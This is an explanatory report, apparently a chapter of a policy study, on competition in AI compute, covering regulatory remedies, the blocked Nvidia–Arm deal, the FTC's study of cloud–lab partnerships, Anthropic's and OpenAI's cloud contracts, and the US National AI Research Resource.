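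The cost to the labs is easier to estimate. If an independent DeepMind rented the 1.58 million H100-equivalents it used in December 2025 at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would owe about $28 billion a year, without Google's advertising profits to draw on. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised very large sums without a parent company, but partly from cloud providers. Separation would also leave the chips with the companies that own them now, so labs would rent from more neutral providers but would have no more of them to choose from.

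### Equal terms for every customer

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company keep both businesses but requires it to treat its own lab like any other customer. Regulated companies traditionally had to file and publish their prices, known as tariffs, and charge every customer the same. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that access rules need pricing rules to work, because a supplier with a duty to serve can still shut out a rival by setting a price the rival can't afford. In some industries, regulators also set the price, at a level that gives the supplier a reasonable return on its investment.

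Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such duties at several stages. TSMC and Nvidia would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud providers would have to serve all customers at published, uniform prices, and companies that sell access to foundation models would owe similar duties to application developers. Vipra and West add marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock, where Amazon would have to treat other companies' models fairly alongside its own.

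Vipra and West report that cloud providers give large AI labs deep discounts, often as part of early deals that include an investment. Requiring uniform prices would end this common practice, which would help labs that have no such deal. It might hurt a start-up that has one, since a cloud provider that must offer everyone the same discount may decide to offer none.

The duty to treat customers equally is hardest to define during a shortage. Suppose customers ask for 150,000 chips and a provider has 100,000. If the provider gives each customer two-thirds of its order, customers will soon learn to order more than they need. Serving them in order of arrival protects incumbents, and an auction favors whoever has the most money. American regulators faced a version of this problem with railway cars. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a railway count the cars carrying its own fuel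 when it divided scarce coal cars among mines. A similar rule would make cloud providers count the chips their own labs use when they divide scarce capacity. Without it, a provider could reserve most of its chips for itself and still meet the duty by dividing the rest equally among customers.

Nondiscrimination rules are also hard to enforce. A cloud provider can delay a rival's delivery by a month or put the rival's servers on a slower network, and give an engineering reason for doing so. Regulators must then audit the provider's decisions or wait for complaints, and Narechania and Sitaraman point out that customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. For this reason, Narechania and Sitaraman consider nondiscrimination rules alone a second-best answer to self-preferencing.

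A duty to serve everyone also needs exceptions. Sitaraman and Narechania's shorter policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that licensing rules could make cloud providers "know their customers", as banks must. It also suggests that the government could license some foundation models for safety, as it does nuclear plants, or restrict entry where competition wastes investment. Nineteenth-century American railways, for example, built competing tracks at great expense, fought over prices and then went bankrupt or merged. Entry restrictions are a strange tool for opponents of monopoly because they protect existing companies, but the brief defends them where regulators also control prices and require universal service.

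### Making it easier to leave

Interoperability rules require competing systems to work together. Telephone regulators made every company connect its network to the others, so a customer of a small company could still call everyone. They also made companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched providers. Both rules weakened the largest network's advantage by making it easier for customers to leave.

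Customers of cloud providers face similar obstacles. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, many contracts last several years, and engineers who know one cloud have to learn another. Narechania and Sitaraman would make clouds work together well enough that a developer could train a model on one and run it on another. They also propose common programming interfaces, so that an application written for OpenAI's model could switch to Google's with little extra work. The EU has already acted on fees. From 12 January 2027, its Data Act forbids providers to charge customers for switching (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*).

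Their most unusual proposal is compulsory federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Each company's computers calculate how its data would change the model's parameters and send only those changes to the others. The company behind a dominant application could then no longer keep all the improvements from its users' data to itself. But each company would have less reason to collect good data if its competitors also benefited. The method also remains technically demanding, and Vipra and West mention communication overhead and the difficulty of combining the results securely.

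In the foreclosure example, easier switching reduces the share of the rival's revenue that a refusal diverts to the provider's own lab. If that share falls to 5 percent, the provider loses money by refusing, even though it still owns a lab. But the benefit depends on another provider having chips available. Switching clouds can therefore be harder than moving a telephone number to a new company, because a lab that needs 100,000 chips cannot move to a cloud that has already rented out all of its chips.

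### Subsidies and customer-owned clouds

Beyond utility law, Narechania and Sitaraman would make competition a criterion for semiconductor grants and for government purchases of AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductors. The programme aims for at least two large clusters of chip factories, but it does not require two independent companies to own them.

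Universities and nonprofits could also own a research cloud together with the government. Customers who own their supplier have no reason to let it overcharge them, since any excess profit comes back to them. Electricity cooperatives and the insurer State Farm already work this way. A cooperative cloud would still have to buy its chips, and the professors want the federal government to support it. They also recommend a public option, a government-run cloud that competes with the private ones.

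### How regulators stopped Nvidia from buying Arm

Blocking a merger is much easier than dividing the combined company later. Merger control's clearest success in the AI supply chain concerned Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to others. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank for $40 billion. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 4–0 to sue to block the deal.

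Arm licensed its chip designs to all sides, including Nvidia and its competitors, so the industry nicknamed it "Switzerland". It sold no finished chips itself. The FTC alleged in its complaint that owning Arm would give Nvidia the ability and the incentive to undermine those competitors, which are the two elements of any foreclosure case. A licence fee is small compared with the price of a finished chip, so Nvidia might have accepted losing some fees in order to sell more chips. The FTC identified three markets at risk: driver-assistance systems for cars, advanced networking devices for data centres, and Arm-based processors for cloud providers.

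Two further allegations did not depend on any refusal to supply. The first was that Nvidia could have seen its competitors' plans, because companies that license Arm's designs routinely share confidential plans with Arm to get technical help. The second was that Arm would have had less reason to pursue inventions that threatened Nvidia's products.

Nvidia offered the European Commission a commitment to keep Arm neutral after the merger. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) recounts that the Commission found the offer inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation, and that the British authority also opposed the deal. The offer was in effect a private nondiscrimination rule, and the Commission's response is consistent with the view that ownership is easier to police than behavior. Belfield adds that regulators can stop a merger without winning in court. Merger agreements usually have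 a deadline after which either side may walk away, and a long investigation can outlast it. Nvidia and Arm also had to satisfy several governments at once, since a global chip business cannot easily leave one country out of a deal.

The parties abandoned the deal in February 2022. SoftBank Group (2022) blamed "significant regulatory challenges" and announced plans to list Arm on the stock market. The FTC then dismissed its complaint, six months before the trial was due to begin. The FTC said this was the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a vertical merger during litigation.

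Arm remained available to everyone, and Google and Microsoft have since introduced Arm-based processors for their clouds. The FTC wanted to protect products like these, though nobody can know whether Nvidia would have prevented them. No judge ruled on the FTC's theory, so the case set no precedent. It also did not affect Nvidia's lead in AI chips, which rests on the company's own designs and software.

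Merger control has the same limit elsewhere in the supply chain. Aguirre found that concentration within each stage came mainly from companies' own growth rather than acquisitions. Google did buy DeepMind, but long before most regulators thought about compute. Aguirre also found that cloud providers and labs mostly formed partnerships instead of merging. The AI Now Institute therefore wants governments to examine partnerships as closely as mergers, and the FTC has studied the largest partnerships.

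### Compute as a unit of enforcement

Antitrust cases against technology companies have often concerned data, which is hard to measure and redistribute. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua proposed compute as a better focus in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and Belfield developed the argument in a 2023 version.

The case for applying these rules to compute begins with detection, since regulators can find and count chips, a point Sastry and colleagues also stress. A regulator cannot compare two companies' datasets by counting records, because a dataset's value depends on how unusual and recent it is and on what its owner may legally do with it. Researchers also understand fairly well how a model's performance improves with compute, which makes it easier for a regulator to connect control of compute to market power.

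Remedies are also simpler for compute than for staff or data, because engineers transferred to a new company can resign and an order to share data may conflict with privacy law. A court could order a company to give competitors access to its chips, or divide a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. In early 2023 Amazon had about 32 percent of the cloud market. Dividing its cloud into two equal companies would reduce that share's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, from 32² = 1,024 to 2 × 16² = 512. Unlike separating clouds from models, this would add another large owner of compute.

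The argument is convincing about hardware, but both halves of Amazon's cloud would also need the software that runs the data centres and the engineers who maintain it, and those engineers can resign too. Each half would have fewer chips to offer for a single very large training run.

A regulator also has to decide which chips belong in the market before calculating a company's share. The 2022 article gives Nvidia 20 percent of graphics processors and Intel 62 percent, because it includes the basic graphics chips in ordinary computers. Sitaraman and Narechania put Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used for AI at between 80 and 95 percent. Nvidia's lawyers would prefer the broader definition, and a court could spend months choosing between the two.

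### Lawsuits, advance rules and new laws

Some of these remedies need only a successful case under existing law, while others require an agency or legislature to create new powers first. The table sets out the main laws available in the US, the EU and the UK.

| Law | What triggers it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act (US, 1890) | An agreement that restrains trade, or monopolization | End an exclusive contract, or break up a monopolist after trial |
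| Clayton Act (US, 1914) | A merger or purchase of shares that may substantially lessen competition | Block or undo the purchase |
| FTC Act (US, 1914) | An unfair method of competition | Order a company to stop |
| Digital Markets Act (EU, 2022) | Designation of a company's service as a "gatekeeper" | Apply a fixed list of duties |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK, 2024) | Designation with "strategic market status" | Apply duties written for that company |

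The Sherman Act would be hard to apply to the foreclosure example. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and no cloud provider has half. Judges are also reluctant to make a company deal with its competitors, as the Supreme Court was in Verizon v. Trinko (2004). Nvidia has a much larger share of its market, so monopoly power would be easier to show in a case about its bundling of CUDA with its chips. The Clayton Act covers purchases of part of a company, so it could apply to a cloud provider's stake in a lab, but the government would still have to show that the stake would probably harm competition.

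Even strong antitrust cases take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the trial court did not decide on remedies until September 2025, with appeals still possible. The AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would be almost a hundred times larger after five years, and a remedy designed for the market at the start of a lawsuit might no longer suit it by the end.

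The Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid this delay. Once the European Commission names a service a gatekeeper, the company must follow the act's rules without any proof that it has abused its position. One rule forbids it to use its business customers' private data to compete with them. The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in November 2025, and in June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the act's numerical thresholds. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission relied on the providers' entrenched positions and the cost of leaving them. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in how businesses chose a cloud.

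Designation would let the Commission require unbundling and interoperability, as Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* explained, although its headline reported the decision before it was made. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft decision, but no decision came in November. On 6 December Pritchard wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designation was coming, but the Commission had not confirmed it. The companies would have six months to comply, so the duties could hardly take effect before June 2027, a year and a half after the investigations began. That is faster than the Google case, though still slow for this industry. The investigations also leave out Google, the largest owner of AI compute.

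The British law gives the Competition and Markets Authority more freedom, because the authority can write requirements for each company it designates. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the authority recommended that it consider Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status in cloud services. A requirement could, for example, cover only a cloud provider's egress fees.

In the US, a general rule barring cloud providers from owning AI labs would almost certainly need a new act of Congress, as the railway rule did in 1906. A court can order one company to divest a business after finding that it broke the law, but that order would not bind its competitors. The AI Now Institute wants clear rules, set before any harm occurs, that stop the largest cloud companies from favoring their own products. Such rules spare regulators from having to prove each abuse, but they also apply where integration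 would have done no harm. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that advance regulation can fail to fix the problem it targets and even keep new companies out, so they recommend it only where its expected benefits outweigh those drawbacks.

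## Partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs under FTC scrutiny

Between 2019 and 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google reportedly invested about $24 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic without buying either company. Outsiders knew the announced sums but little about what the companies had promised each other. In January 2024 the FTC began investigating the terms, using a power that doesn't require a merger or a suspected offence.

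### The 6(b) study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC compel companies to answer questions about their business. The agency sent orders under this section to Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It chose their three partnerships because press reports suggested these were the largest of their kind. It demanded the contracts, each company's reasons for the deal, internal studies of the deal's effect on competition, and details of regular meetings between the partners.

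The companies supplied information until September 2024. The FTC's technology staff published their findings on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff took the sums in this table from press reports and company announcements.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported promise to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
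| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, define a market, or measure any effect on prices or competitors. They collected evidence only from the parties to the deals, not from rival clouds or start-ups. They also anonymized much of the evidence to protect trade secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership, and the other two may have had quite different terms.

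### What the contracts gave each side

The cloud companies received shares in the labs or rights to their profits. OpenAI reportedly capped Microsoft's share of its profits at $92 billion, while Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The cloud companies also reportedly received part of the labs' revenue, including revenue from customers who bought directly from the lab. Revenue sharing gives a cloud provider a reason to help its partner and less reason to want competing labs to succeed.

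At least one contract let the investing cloud company's executives consult with the lab's management, and at least one promised them advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Exclusivity restricted the labs more directly. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. At least one lab also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold itself.

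In return, the labs got compute at a discount. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI chips to customers who committed for three years, and FTC staff found that some partners got significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones. The staff could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices. If so, the discounts were for being a big customer, and a lab could get one without selling any shares.

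The contracts differed most on intellectual property. According to The Information, Microsoft had access to the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenAI's GPT-4, but Google and Amazon had no access to Anthropic's. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said in 2023 that the company could continue the work on its own if OpenAI disappeared.

FTC staff found that one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. At one meeting, a cloud company's executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice, in their own laboratory and in their partner's. A partnership can thus help a cloud company start competing in AI models or discourage it from doing so.

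The investors also received business information from their partners. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need for years to come. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some partners exchanged engineers, who could spend most of their time at the other company, and one respondent called these engineers the main way to transfer technology.

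The partners also collaborated on chip design. Anthropic advised Amazon on its Trainium chips, and OpenAI tested the design of Microsoft's Maia. One cloud company wanted to keep a major lab from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. This cooperation could weaken Nvidia's hold on chip design, which critics of concentration should welcome. But Amazon supplies Trainium only through its own cloud, so a lab that adapts its software to the chip finds it harder to leave.

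### A dollar of circular spending

The labs agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud provider pays $1 for shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend 80 cents of it on the provider's compute. The lab has 20 cents left for salaries and other costs. Chips, power and staff cost the provider 48 cents, so it earns 32 cents on the sale. (These numbers are invented.) The provider owns shares with a price of $1 but is out of pocket by only

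$1.00 − $0.80 + $0.48 = $0.68.

If the lab goes bankrupt, the provider loses 68 cents where an ordinary investor would lose the whole dollar. The provider can also outbid ordinary investors. Since 32 percent of what it pays comes back as profit, it could offer $1.47 for shares that a pension fund values at $1 and still be only $1 out of pocket. These advantages may help explain why cloud companies became by far the largest source of money and compute for OpenAI and Anthropic.

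The advantage depends on the provider having spare chips. In a shortage, the provider could have earned the same 32 cents from another customer, so the shares cost it the full dollar. But a shortage also makes it safer to build data centres for a lab. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

Circular spending also makes sales figures harder to interpret. The provider in the example reports 80 cents of revenue that was originally its own cash. The sale is real, since the lab uses the compute, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside the partnership wants to pay for AI.

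One of the cloud companies had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the prospect of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the deal.

Cloud companies' investments have since become a smaller part of what the labs spend. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. In 2026 Amazon offered up to $25 billion more in return for more than $100 billion of spending over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Even if Amazon invests the full amount and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, three-quarters of the spending has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

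### Three areas to watch, and two dissents

FTC staff ended their report with three "areas to watch", the first of which was access to compute and engineers. A provider with a stake in one lab might limit the compute it rents to others, which is the foreclosure problem that structural separation is meant to prevent. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed many chips for a short time and could not sign long contracts. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding.

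These documents show how hard the shortage was on small developers, but not that a cloud company turned anyone away to protect its partner. A provider with no stake in any lab would also prefer customers who sign long contracts. On engineers, FTC staff pointed to three deals in 2024 in which the chief executives of AI start-ups joined cloud companies. Inflection's went to Microsoft, Adept's to Amazon and Character.AI's to Google.

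Switching costs were another concern. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Switching takes more work if a lab also changes chips. Contractual spending commitments make switching harder too, because a lab that has promised billions to one provider has less to spend with another.

FTC staff also worried about the cloud companies' access to sensitive information. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run model marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, and can see which models customers choose, even when the developer is not a partner. At least one of the three compared how much customers used its own models and other developers' models, and based business decisions on the result.

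Two Republican members of the commission voted to publish the report but dissented from this part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it speculation. The study had covered only three partnerships and taken less than a year, and staff wrote that the effect on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat.

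Holyoak (2025) shared these objections in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She proposed that future research instead examine whether contracts between cloud companies and labs contain terms that restrict free speech. The study had no evidence on that either, so her question was at least as speculative as the ones she objected to.

The dissenters were right that the study could not show harm to competition, but their objection applies more to the section's claims about access to compute than to its claims about confidential information. Staff had documents showing that the cloud companies received confidential information, and were speculating only about whether the companies would misuse it. They had much less evidence that a partnership had deprived any other lab of compute.

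### The investigation of Microsoft

Ferguson became chair of the FTC three days after the report came out and took over a separate investigation of Microsoft, which his predecessor, Lina Khan, had opened in late 2024. Unlike a 6(b) study, that investigation could lead to a lawsuit. The agency had spent more than a year informally interviewing competitors and business partners before it sent Microsoft a detailed demand for information, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024).

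Most of the FTC's questions concerned software licences. Critics say that rules Microsoft introduced in 2019 make it harder, more expensive or impossible to use some Windows and Office products on rival clouds. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that about a third of the questions dealt with AI. The FTC asked about Microsoft's spending on model training and its struggle to find enough compute for its customers.

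The AI questions reflected the FTC's concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. A month after its $10 billion investment in 2023, Microsoft began launching products with OpenAI's technology, and it cut back its internal AI effort (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025). If the investment caused the cutback, it removed a potential competitor much as a merger would have. Microsoft has since returned to developing large models of its own, so any loss of competition may have been temporary.

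In early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, which gave it the outside evidence that the 6(b) study lacked. It asked how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with Windows and Office, a question that recalls the US government's 1990s case over Microsoft's web browser. In June the agency was still gathering information about business agreements, licences and whether Microsoft's products work with other companies', according to Network World's *FTC broadens Microsoft probe to cloud, AI, and software bundling* (2026). Such investigations can end without the FTC bringing a case.

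The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas are part of a consumer-protection inquiry that reportedly concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry has no known connection to the labs' cloud contracts.

### Other authorities

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law and closed all three reviews. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not meet the thresholds for a merger investigation, partly because Anthropic's UK revenue was too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.

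The CMA took much longer to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. The CMA took into account that the companies had loosened their cloud terms that January. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger, but cleared it. Tech.co's *FTC Launches Huge Scrutiny of Microsoft's Many Businesses* reports that the European Commission also considered investigating the OpenAI partnership but dropped the idea.

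British scrutiny then moved from the partnerships to the cloud companies' wider power. The CMA's inquiry group had recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status in cloud services. In October 2026 the CMA proposed that status for Microsoft in business software instead. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) lists Windows, Office-type software and databases among the products concerned. The CMA is also examining whether other AI companies can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A rule on this would help labs sell their models but wouldn't help them get compute.

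The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up a partnership. After winning its search-monopoly case against Google, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower the company's value and make raising money harder. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

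Google's investment has since grown. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at about 14 percent, capped at 15 percent, and reported that Google might invest up to $40 billion more. Anthropic's objection shows a difficulty with separating labs from their investors. The remedy was meant to make AI companies more independent of Google, but Anthropic, the company most affected, was more worried about losing its funding than about Google's influence.

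### How OpenAI ended its exclusive deal

Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in stages. In January 2025 it let OpenAI use other clouds for new capacity, provided that Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud until April 2026.

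Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms, which let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. New products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20 percent. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence, a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, so the two companies do not have to agree on when that has happened.

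In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft also kept its 27 percent stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, so it still profits when OpenAI sells a model through Amazon.

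Commercial pressure can explain most of these changes. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it did not have enough AI capacity, and FTC staff cite a press report from that October in which OpenAI's leaders complained that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. A supplier that cannot fill its customer's orders gains little from exclusivity and frustrates the customer. Regulators may have added to the pressure, but none ordered the changes.

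### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic began with Google and Amazon and has kept adding suppliers. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. From May to October 2026 it signed contracts with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic has also spent years developing software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Such software reduces the technical switching costs that worried the FTC's staff.

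The contracts are much harder to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum amounts that Anthropic disclosed in November as it prepared to go public.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

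Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the compute. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Microsoft's contract is slightly more flexible, because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

The three contracts make up about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments that Anthropic listed at the time. That total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of compute on Google's chips for 2028 to 2031. Including it would raise the three companies' share to about 40 percent. A week later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch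 to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, though it also had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments to it than it has made to cloud companies. Most of them pay for what they use and can stop at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies and would have to renegotiate with suppliers that also sell competing models.

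Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A marketplace owner could hurt Anthropic without withholding chips, for example by promoting its own model more prominently.

By contrast, the cloud companies have little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board. A merger authority that looked only at voting rights would see almost no influence. But Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might prioritize their own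 need for compute, or use what they learn about its business to compete with it.

To reduce this dependence, Anthropic has begun to lease data centres that outside partners build and manage. It has committed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. But Google and Amazon are among the largest potential sources of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute.

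### Who gained bargaining power

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a stronger position than when the FTC began its study. If Microsoft had cut OpenAI off in 2023, OpenAI would have had no other cloud ready to run its models. If Microsoft did so in 2026, OpenAI would lose a very important supplier but could keep operating on other clouds. Each lab can also use competing offers from cloud companies to negotiate when it orders new capacity.

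This power is greatest before a lab signs a contract. Afterwards, the lab has to pay for years, even if a competitor offers better chips or its own customers leave. The commitment also protects the lab, because a supplier that withheld promised compute would break the contract and risk losing tens of billions of dollars. A shorter contract gives less protection. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX, which trains competing models, let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper compute, but SpaceX could also take the chips back.

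Smaller labs have probably gained least. OpenAI and Anthropic can diversify their cloud suppliers because cloud companies compete for customers that spend tens of billions of dollars. A start-up that needs a thousand chips for a month is a much less valuable customer, and the big labs' long contracts reserve capacity it might otherwise have rented. The FTC's staff did not know whether the cloud company that turned start-ups away in 2023 later had more capacity for them, and no authority has published a follow-up.

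No competition authority has blocked, undone or rewritten any of the three partnerships. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024 while regulators were examining the relationship, but it continued to receive information from OpenAI and meet with it regularly. The most consequential decision may still come from the EU, where the Commission's preliminary case for designating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers rests partly on their AI partnerships.

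The 6(b) study made the workings of the partnerships public, though mostly without names. To sell shares, Anthropic has since had to disclose under securities law how much it owes each cloud company, when the contracts end and on what grounds it can cancel them. Its prospectus now provides more information than the FTC's published report about whether Anthropic could afford to leave Amazon.

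## The US National AI Research Resource

Antitrust law and utility rules govern what companies do with their chips but mostly leave ownership unchanged. A government can also supply compute itself. The best-known American programme that does this is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Through it, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, offers scientists and teachers free time on computers owned by universities, government laboratories and companies.

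### Why a government might supply compute

The simplest reason for public compute is to give researchers computing power they can't afford. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) bases this case on the economics of public goods. Anyone can use a published scientific result, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A university therefore earns too little from a discovery to pay for chips, however valuable the discovery is to everyone else. Companies can sell what they make, and they produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models that Stanford University's AI Index recorded for 2025. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites that figure and argues that better access to compute would give universities and hospitals more say over what people use AI for.

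A public supplier could also put pressure on private prices. Ganesh Sitaraman, one of the two law professors who want utility rules for AI, wrote a book with Anne Alstott in 2019 about the "public option", a service that the government provides alongside private companies, such as the postal service alongside private couriers. Sitaraman and Pascal apply the idea to AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They want the US government to build and run its own data centres, train models in them, organize public data for AI developers and hire engineers. They expect private suppliers to face more competition even if only public bodies can use these resources, because an agency that disliked private offers could do the work itself.

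How much a public cloud pushes down private clouds' prices depends on its spare capacity. In an invented example, private clouds charge $3 an hour for a chip that costs $2 an hour to own and run, and a public cloud offers the same chip for $2.20. If the public cloud can take everyone who wants to switch, private clouds will have to cut their price to about $2.20. If it has room for only one customer in a hundred, it fills up and the other ninety-nine keep paying $3. A small public cloud would still be useful because the officials who run it know what a chip-hour costs and can tell when a contractor is overcharging.

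The most ambitious purpose of public compute is to offset the power of private AI companies. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk, who acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld his company's Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. A government that relies on a handful of AI companies runs a similar risk of losing service. With its own data centres and staff, it could carry on without them and also work on problems that don't attract investors, such as improving veterans' benefits.

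These purposes need very different amounts of compute. Any amount helps the researcher who gets it. A price benchmark needs enough capacity to serve customers who leave a private cloud, and a counterweight needs enough to train or run a model that could replace a private one.

### From a 2020 law to an operations centre

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up the NAIRR Task Force to plan a shared national system for AI research. The task force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and software in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. Each round of equipment would run for six years, so the system would always have some recent hardware. An independent operating organization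 would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators another $5 million. The task force wanted the system to have both capacity (room for many users) and capability (machines large enough to train resource-intensive models).

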